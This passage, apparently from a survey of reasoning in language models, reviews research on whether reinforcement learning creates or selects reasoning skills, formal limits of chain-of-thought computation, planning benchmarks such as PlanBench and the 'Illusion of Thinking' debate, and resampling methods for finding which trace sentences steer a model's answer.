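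The definition of "recovery" includes cases where the model didn't notice and repair a mistake. One of the seven failures is the lucky guess, which requires a correct answer, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. On MATH-500, GPT-4o flagged lucky guesses in 7.9% of the reasoning models' traces and 3.6% of the others'. On LogiQA2 the order reversed, as it did for the recovery rates, with figures of 4.4% and 11.8%. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that lucky guesses make up more than half of the recoveries on MATH-500 for both groups, so the gap between 40.8% and 17.8% isn't a clean measure of repair. Some repair does seem to happen, because among traces with a failure, those with self-correction were correct far more often than those without.

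### Whether training creates skills or selects them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason in new ways or makes it use skills it already had. Supporters of the second view note that the model learns only from responses it has written itself, so if it never reaches a correct answer, it gets no useful signal. They also point to pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes results in which training left pass@k unchanged or lower when k was large. The base model could already find those solutions, but less reliably.

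DeepSeek's account of its base model fits this view. The web pages in the model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that the base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning and could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Other studies have found large rises in pass@k after training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple sub-skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model didn't produce. This blurs the distinction between selecting existing behaviour and producing new behaviour. For example, if a solution needs five good choices in a row and a model makes each with probability 0.1, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, it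 will succeed 59% of the time, even though the base model could already make every one of those choices. The review concludes that training mostly selects existing behaviour where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's abilities.

Two groups approached the question by intervening in base models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) first used patterns in each model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they found a vector that steered the base model towards that kind of step. They then ran the base model and the reasoning model side by side, and kept the next token whenever both models predicted the same one. When the predictions differed, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category,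 and the base model wrote the token with that category's vector added.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematical problems. It needed steering on about 5–12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the category at random, the hybrid closed 20–28% of the gap in the two models they tested. On the two harder sets, the hybrids for the two largest models closed 49–60% of the gap.

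The hybrid worked much less well for reasoning models trained to imitate another model's traces. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for these models, but that figure matches their detailed results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The four models trained by imitation alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the models trained by imitation learned.

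In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses with the base model, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens in this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. It also made the responses nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

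The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement on its own. Inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. That benefit evidently depended on where the trained model changed course and what it wrote there, not just on the reflective words.

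These interventions were more substantial than the small percentages of tokens suggest. In both experiments the trained model ran at every step, and its choices determined where to intervene. Changing one early token can also change thousands of later ones. The results are good evidence that the base models could carry out most of the steps, at least in mathematics, but they don't show that the base models could have decided when to take them.

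These findings conflict less than they seem to with the claim that reinforcement learning develops strategic planning, because deciding when to check a result or change method is a large part of what people mean by strategy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, after following eight models through training. They labelled three- to five-word phrases that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", as "planning tokens" and everything else as "execution tokens".

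Wang and colleagues describe two overlapping phases of training. The models first became more confident in calculations and other routine steps. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with accuracy and trace length. The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed traces, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other kinds.

To test whether planning phrases drive the improvement, Wang and colleagues changed GRPO to favour them. If A is a response's advantage, each token in a planning phrase gets A + 0.2|A|. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, so in the museum example a planning phrase in a correct trace would go from +0.75 to +0.90, and one in a wrong trace from −0.25 to −0.20. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% with this change, compared with 24.9% with ordinary GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the differences were small, and scores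 fell on two of the six benchmarks.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But the change makes planning phrases more likely whether or not the model acts on them, and the model may vary its phrases more without varying its plans more. Giving the same boost to the same number of randomly chosen tokens would help show whether the effect is specific to planning phrases.

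The claim also depends on a broad meaning of "planning". Wang and colleagues include phrases for backtracking and trying alternatives, which Nyandwi and colleagues count as self-correction and hypothesis testing. Both groups may well have observed the same change under different names. Wang and colleagues trace the strategic layer to human-written solutions in the base model's training data, and say that reinforcement learning rediscovers it. This is close to Venhoff and colleagues' view that the base model already had the steps and training taught it when to use them.

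## What written steps let a model compute, and which planning tasks remain hard

Reinforcement learning seems to teach a model when to use reasoning steps more than how to carry them out. The model still has to write the steps down, even though it can hold a rhyme in its activations for a whole line. This is largely because writing lets the network do more computation in sequence. Writing the steps down helps a model follow a plan and check it, but it is less clear how much it helps the model find one.

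### Why a written step adds computation

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with many consecutive steps can require more layers than the model has. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again to continue the calculation.

Suppose block A stands on block B, and block C stands alone. Someone moves A onto C, B onto A, B onto the table, A onto B, and C onto A. A model that writes steps could record the arrangement after each move, listing each stack from the bottom up:

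- Start: B–A and C
- Move 1: B and C–A
- Move 2: C–A–B
- Move 3: C–A and B
- Move 4: C and B–A
- Move 5: B–A–C

Each line depends only on the line above and one move, so the work per line stays the same however many moves there are. A model that answers directly has to work out the last line from the first without writing the lines in between.

The model can work out some of the arrangement while reading the moves, because the activations at each move can hold information about the arrangement so far. But a layer can only use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so a longer list of moves doesn't give the network more layers. A network with dozens of layers could probably handle five moves, but for five thousand it would need a shortcut that avoids going through them one by one. Complexity theorists believe that some problems have no such shortcut.

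### What the formal result proves

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They asked which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it may write before answering depends on the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
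|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The general result behind most of this table is

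TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within the given number of steps and the given amount of memory, respectively, ignoring constant factors. To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine and looks back at earlier tokens to recover what the machine stored.

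The blocks puzzle fits the third row. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a finite-state machine can track them. A transformer can do the same if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the number of moves. Without written steps, no transformer design can handle every finite-state machine, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe. Transformers can still simulate some of these machines directly, so the theorem doesn't rule out a direct answer to this particular puzzle.

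The positive results also depend on four assumptions about the network. The precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Each attention head divides all its attention equally among the positions it selects. A position cannot attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. Real models don't match this description exactly. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the last three assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who used fixed precision and also found that written steps let a network with few layers solve inherently serial problems.

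These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Models can also add serial computation without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run their activations through the same layers repeatedly.

Choosing moves is also much harder than following a list of them. If three moves are possible at every turn, there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Written steps let a model try some of these sequences and keep a record of what it has tried, but a trace can cover only a tiny part of a large search unless the model finds a good way to narrow it down.

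### o1 on PlanBench

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested the preview version of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model to get wide attention. They used PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had maintained since 2022. In the main problems, the model gets a starting arrangement of three to five blocks and a goal, and must find moves that lead from one to the other. The plans take 2 to 16 steps.

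The best earlier language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the 600 problems, while o1-preview solved 97.8%. The earlier models received a prompt with one example or none. This seems closest to asking for a direct answer, since Valmeekam and colleagues discuss chain-of-thought prompting as a separate method and call it brittle. Llama might therefore have closed part of the 35-point gap if it had been asked to write steps.

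A version called Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems by changing the words for blocks and moves. Earlier models all solved fewer than 5% of these, but o1-preview solved 52.8%. In case o1-preview had seen the disguised version in training, the researchers also tested it with random strings in place of the words, and it still solved 37.3%. The model had learned to do more than recognise familiar blocks problems, though much of its success still depended on the wording.

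o1-preview's performance also fell sharply as problems required more steps. It solved 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The number of reasoning tokens levelled off on longer problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit in this early version was lowering its accuracy.

They also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27% of these as impossible and returned an empty plan for 19%. For the other 54%, it wrote a full plan that could not work. Proving that no plan exists means ruling out every sequence of moves, whereas solving a problem means finding just one that works.

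### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by a group at Apple in June 2025, made a stronger claim, using four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of N disks to another peg one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were a checkers puzzle and a blocks puzzle.

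"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The non-reasoning versions could still write steps in their replies, so they are probably closer to a model asked to write out its steps than to one answering directly. On small puzzles they did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on medium puzzles, but both groups scored close to zero on large ones.

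The traces also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, Claude often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the solution late. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, even though they were far below their token limits.

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the algorithm. The researchers read this as a weakness in following logical steps. The result also implies that difficulty finding the method had not caused the earlier failures.

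### Output limits, impossible puzzles and execution

Replies appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had wrongly penalised models for not solving unsolvable puzzles. They dropped those cases in a revised version of their paper, but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution.

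Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing one output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't easily explain why, with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

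When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a firm statistical result, and the experiment shows only that the models could state a well-known algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models the algorithm didn't help them carry it out.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) attributes the models' failures to errors in execution. If each move is correct with probability p, the chance of m correct moves in a row is pᵐ. A 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 8,191 moves, so a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would finish without an error only 44% of the time.

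A constant error rate per move explains why long lists of moves tend to contain errors, but it would put the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10, so the larger puzzle somehow made the early moves harder too.

Khan and colleagues also tried River Crossing with OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed with five pairs and sometimes said the puzzle was impossible, although it can be solved. With a Python interpreter, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method was wrong, but it discovered this by running a simulation and switched to another. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used the same tool to carry out a flawed method without noticing the problem. These were individual conversations, so they illustrate a possible difference between the models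 but don't measure it.

The Tower of Hanoi results seem to reflect mainly execution. Lawsen notes that choosing each move takes almost no work, so the puzzle requires many steps but hardly any search. The three-pair River Crossing failures are better evidence of a planning problem, because a short solution exists. The Blocks World results are ambiguous because the prompt asked for the shortest plan, which is NP-hard to find, but the researchers accepted any valid plan.

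### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested execution separately by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models only had to look up numbers in a table and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were nearly perfect on a single turn.

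Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps. The same improvement raises the model's score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

In practice, models became more likely to make a mistake once the text contained their earlier mistakes, so errors were not independent. Making models larger did not fix this. Letting them write a reasoning trace instead of answering directly greatly reduced the problem and let them complete much longer tasks in one turn.

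A wrong result at the end of a long task is therefore weak evidence of a bad plan. The model may have had a sound plan but made an arithmetic mistake at step 200, which led to more mistakes.

### Where newer models stand

Newer models have made much of this evidence out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help, solved about 97% of problems in four parts of PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld. Results still vary between models. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with a system that translated the problems into a formal language for a planning program. With that system, it solved every problem in three of the four parts.

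PlanBench is now too easy to show the limits of the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some of the blocks tasks have 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

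| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The prompt showed the earlier language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, finished plans as examples, so they were probably answering almost directly. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to reasoning training, which is likely but hard to confirm because the two models also differ in other ways.

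Gemini's traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains, so recognising the domain can't account for most of its success.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and needs almost no search, though it may take more moves than necessary. The tests accept any valid plan, so extra moves don't lower the score. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in a domain with a repetitive pattern of actions, but it solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Sokoban (15 against 22) and Rovers (16 against 31). A fixed routine may help less in Sokoban because a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

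ARC-AGI-3 tests planning without stating the rules. A model has to explore small game-like environments and work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September on the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, so a result can depend heavily on the software around the model. All these scores belong to reasoning models, so they measure recent progress but not the effect of reasoning training.

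### Two abilities behind one planning score

A total score can hide that a model has improved at one part of planning but not another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for such differences in ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions, with 130 of each of eight kinds. Three kinds ask which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and where a given plan first goes wrong. Three others ask whether a fact could ever become true, which action could never become possible, and which fact must become true at some point in every successful plan. The last two ask for a useful next action and for steps that a plan could omit.

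They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, under three conditions:

- Direct answering, with the model's reasoning mode off and examples that contained only answers.
- A reasoning trace, with the reasoning mode on and examples that showed steps.
- A scratchpad, in which the model worked as an agent and kept files listing the states to explore, the states it had visited, its dead ends and its candidate answers.

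Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models like those that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The best compromise between fit and simplicity assumed two abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulties. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If θ₂ − b₂ is −2, the second part is about 0.12. Raising θ₁ − b₁ from 0 to 3 then raises p only from 6% to 11%, and no further increase in θ₁ could take it above 12%. If the abilities could substitute for each other, so that p = σ(θ₁ − b₁ + θ₂ − b₂), the same increase would raise p from 12% to 73%.

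The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, matters most for judging actions and the changes they cause. The second, structural enumeration, matters most for judging which states are reachable. Huang and colleagues estimated how each ability varied with model size and condition, with direct answering as the baseline.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
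|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning trace instead of direct answering | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of direct answering | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Longer reasoning was associated with better judgements about actions and state changes, but not about reachability. Seven of the eight models with a working scratchpad were no more accurate overall with it than with an ordinary trace. On 800 items, the larger Qwen3.5 model scored 47.8% with direct answers, 62.0% with a trace and 53.6% with the scratchpad. On the quarter of items that depended most on judging reachability, it scored about 5.5% with a trace and 1.0% with the scratchpad.

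An agent failed one delivery puzzle despite taking careful notes. It had to name an action that could never become possible. It correctly noted that planes can fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from where the plane started. It wrote a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, but it never checked, and it answered with a flight that was possible from the start.

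### Whether models can use an enumeration they cannot produce

Huang and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model under different conditions to find out where it goes wrong on reachability questions. In one condition, the model wrote a program to list the reachable states. In another, the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable facts or actions, shortened where it was too long. In a third, the model analysed failed attempts and tried again.

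| Question | Ordinary trace | Model's own program | List supplied | Review and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can this fact become true? | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Which fact must every plan make true? | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The results support the conclusion that the model can use an enumeration but can't reliably produce one. Lists with false entries made accuracy much lower than with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model was evidently using the content. Most of the failed programs described the puzzle incorrectly and so explored the wrong states.

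The other two questions support it much less. A list of reachable facts doesn't directly show which of them are unavoidable, so the lack of improvement in the second row isn't surprising. The third row is harder to explain, because the answer should be any action missing from the list. Reviewing and retrying also raised the estimate of the second ability, which conflicts with the researchers' claim that only changing who does the enumeration affects it.

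Offering possible answers raised scores far more. With a reasoning trace, average accuracy on the impossible-action question was 2.8% when models had to supply the action, 63.0% when they judged a proposed answer with yes or no, and 69.0% when they chose from four options. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on multiple choice, so the multiple-choice result is much stronger evidence of ability. Recognising an impossible action is evidently much easier for these models than finding one.

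Huang and colleagues did not test the latest proprietary systems, and they acknowledge that larger models or different training might produce better structural reasoning. Their two-ability formula came from an analysis of only 27 combinations of model and condition, and the way the benchmark divides questions into types may have shaped the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at writing whole plans doesn't establish that it has better structural reasoning, because a model can often find one working plan without knowing which states are unreachable.

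### Correct information behind wrong judgements

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the Qwen3.5 models' activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared these predictions with the models' own verdicts. Averaged over model sizes and conditions, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, and in 18% both were wrong.

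The difference was largest for questions about what an action would change. Probes reached 88% on these questions, and in 45% of cases they were right when the model was wrong. They reached 71% on whether a fact could become true and about 58% on the other two reachability questions. The models seem to have had much of the information they needed about state changes but not used it in their answers. For reachability, the information was often missing or hard to extract.

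The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on answers already marked valid or invalid. The information a probe reads may also have no effect on the output, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. But the result affects how we should explain an error. If a model misjudges what a move would do to the blocks, its trace may read as though it never worked out the new arrangement, even though its activations may have distinguished the right arrangement from the wrong one.

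## Which written sentences steer the answer

The couplet experiments examined the network's activations to explain how a model wrote a single word. That approach is hard to extend to a reasoning trace, because a trace of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 forward passes. An account of the last pass might show how the model copied "river" into its answer from the sentence above, but not why it had compared the river route with the others.

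*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) proposes explaining reasoning traces sentence by sentence. A sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one step of the reasoning, whereas a paragraph may mix several steps. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of the trace, so it can change everything that follows.

The trace is also only one of many that the model could have written, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is not enough to show what caused an answer. Suppose a model working on the museum question writes that the market street is closed, then recommends the river. If it would have noticed the closure eventually in almost every run, writing that sentence at that point made little difference. If it would have noticed in only half of them, the sentence may have decided the answer. The trace is the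 same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what else the model might have written.

### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

Bogdan and colleagues estimate the effect of a sentence Sᵢ on the final answer in four steps:

1. They cut the trace just before Sᵢ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each of these continuations, called rollouts, starts with a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ.
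2. They cut the trace just after Sᵢ and generate another 100 rollouts, all of which keep it.
3. From the first group, they use only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A second model converts sentences to vectors, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for such pairs.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two groups.

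The third step matters because a rollout that replaces "The market street is closed" with "That street is shut" provides almost no evidence about the effect of leaving the closure out.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces Sᵢ, and Q(a) is the share when Sᵢ stays, the counterfactual importance of Sᵢ is

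KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

For each answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares and weights it by how common the answer is without the sentence, then adds up the results. Suppose 90% of rollouts recommend the river and 10% the market when the model keeps the sentence about the closure, but 40% recommend the river and 60% the market when it writes something else. The importance is then 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the shares were the same in both groups, it would be zero. A high value means that the sentence changed the answers, whether or not it improved them.

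The researchers applied this method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved in 25–75% of attempts, since resampling reveals little if the answer is always the same. For each problem they took one trace with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, including calculations (33% of sentences), recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and "uncertainty management" (14%), which covers expressions of doubt and backtracking.

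### Why a forced answer favours calculations

An older method that takes less compute is to interrupt the trace after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this and found that calculations changed the answers most. With resampling, however, they found that plans and uncertainty management had more effect than calculations or recalled facts, and they saw the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

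The two methods give different results because a plan is of little use to a model that can't carry it out. If we interrupt the museum trace after "I need to compare the other two", the model hasn't yet added up either route, so its immediate answer may not improve until it has written 5 + 6 = 11 and 6 + 4 = 10. Under resampling, the model can go on to do those sums, so the plan gets credit for leading to them. The sums may get little credit, because a model that has decided to compare the routes will nearly always write them.

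Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. A forced answer shows what the model can conclude from the text so far, while resampling shows where the trace could have gone differently. A calculation can therefore be essential to the answer and still have almost no counterfactual importance. So resampling is good for finding where a run went right or wrong, but it is a poor guide to which sentences we could delete.

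### How many bits hexadecimal 66666 has

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits give 20 bits. But the first 6 is 0110, and we don't count a zero at the front of a number, so the answer is 19.

The model began with the shortcut, multiplying five by four to get 20, and then questioned whether that was always right. In sentence 12 it proposed converting the number to make sure, or at least checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposed calculating the value in decimal and working out how many bits that would need.

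In resampling, the share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal sentence 13's role. A reader might well pick sentence 12 as the turning point instead, since it expresses doubt about the wrong answer and names the reason it is wrong.

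Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. In two of them, the model proposed converting the number, either to decimal or step by step, and these led to the correct answer. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them started by writing the first digit as 0110, which includes the crucial zero. The method in the original trace helped because it gave the right answer without the model having to notice the zero.

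The model then calculated that 66666 is 419,430 in decimal. This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits. The model noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and only in sentence 66 suggested that leading zeros might not count. This explains the discrepancy correctly, but it came 25 sentences after the model first reached 19, so it would be a mistake to read it as the reason for the answer.

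### Checks based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that some sentences matter more than others. For each attention head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, attention was concentrated on a few sentences, and these sentences were mostly the same across receiver heads. They were more often plans, expressions of doubt or checks than calculations.

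Disabling many receiver heads reduced accuracy moderately more than disabling other heads. With all 1,920 heads active, the model solved 64% of a set of mathematical problems. Accuracy fell to 28% when the 512 strongest receiver heads were disabled, and to 37% when the 512 disabled heads were mainly others in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the figures were 49% and 53% respectively.

Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence has an effect, so the researchers also blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the 66666 trace, this test linked sentence 12 to the later discovery that 19 and 20 conflict and to the explanation about leading zeros. Sentence 12 therefore influenced the trace, even though it didn't raise the chance of a correct answer.

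Both measures agreed only modestly with resampling. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences under resampling was 0.22. For blocked attention, it was 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, so the methods seem to detect something in common, but the correlations are too weak for attention to replace resampling when assessing a particular sentence. Checks, for example, received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had relatively low counterfactual importance.

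*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and also found that many of the most attended sentences were plans or reflections. It repeated the attention measure without resampling, so it adds less support than it seems to.

### Whether plans matter most in other models

A larger resampling study gives a less favourable picture of plans. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) generated 50 rollouts from each step of traces by small Qwen3 models. They define a step's importance as its advantage, the probability of reaching the trace's original answer after the step minus the probability before it. They count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 0.1.

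Consequential steps were rare. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on, calculations and uncertainty management were the most likely to be consequential in traces that ended correctly, while the statement of the final answer was the most likely in traces that ended wrongly. Uncertainty management ranks high in both studies, but plans rank high only in the work of Bogdan and colleagues. The studies differ in model size, choice of problems and step length, so we can't tell which difference matters. A very small model may make more mistakes in its calculations, so more of them can change the outcome.

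Du and colleagues also give an example of how hard it is to tell from the wording which steps matter. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and this had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Training a model for the task helped a great deal on traces with wrong answers, but much less on those with correct answers.

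For some traces, no sentence is decisive. With reasoning mode on, 61% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses were more likely than not to end correctly at every step. With reasoning mode off, the model wrote far fewer steps, and the figure was 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that turning reasoning mode on, like using a larger model, helps mainly by making more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". That seems too strong, because every rollout still included the rest of the reasoning. A model that reliably writes the steps it needs would produce the same result, even if it could not answer without them.

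Studies using other methods also find that few steps matter, but their results differ on where those steps are. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that it often reached its final level in a single step, well before the end of the trace. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead describes influential and "decorative" steps as interleaved. If so, cutting the trace at one point could not separate them.

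### Ideas that return after removal

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea. If a model doesn't mention the closed street at one point, it may do so ten sentences later. Rollouts with and without the original sentence will then tend to reach the same answer, and the sentence will look unimportant even if the answer depends on the information.

Macar and colleagues correct for this by resampling repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they search the rest of the rollout for the closest match to it. If the match is too similar, they cut the text there and resample again, and they continue until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance as before, but the group without Sᵢ contains only rollouts in which no sentence from position i onwards resembles it:

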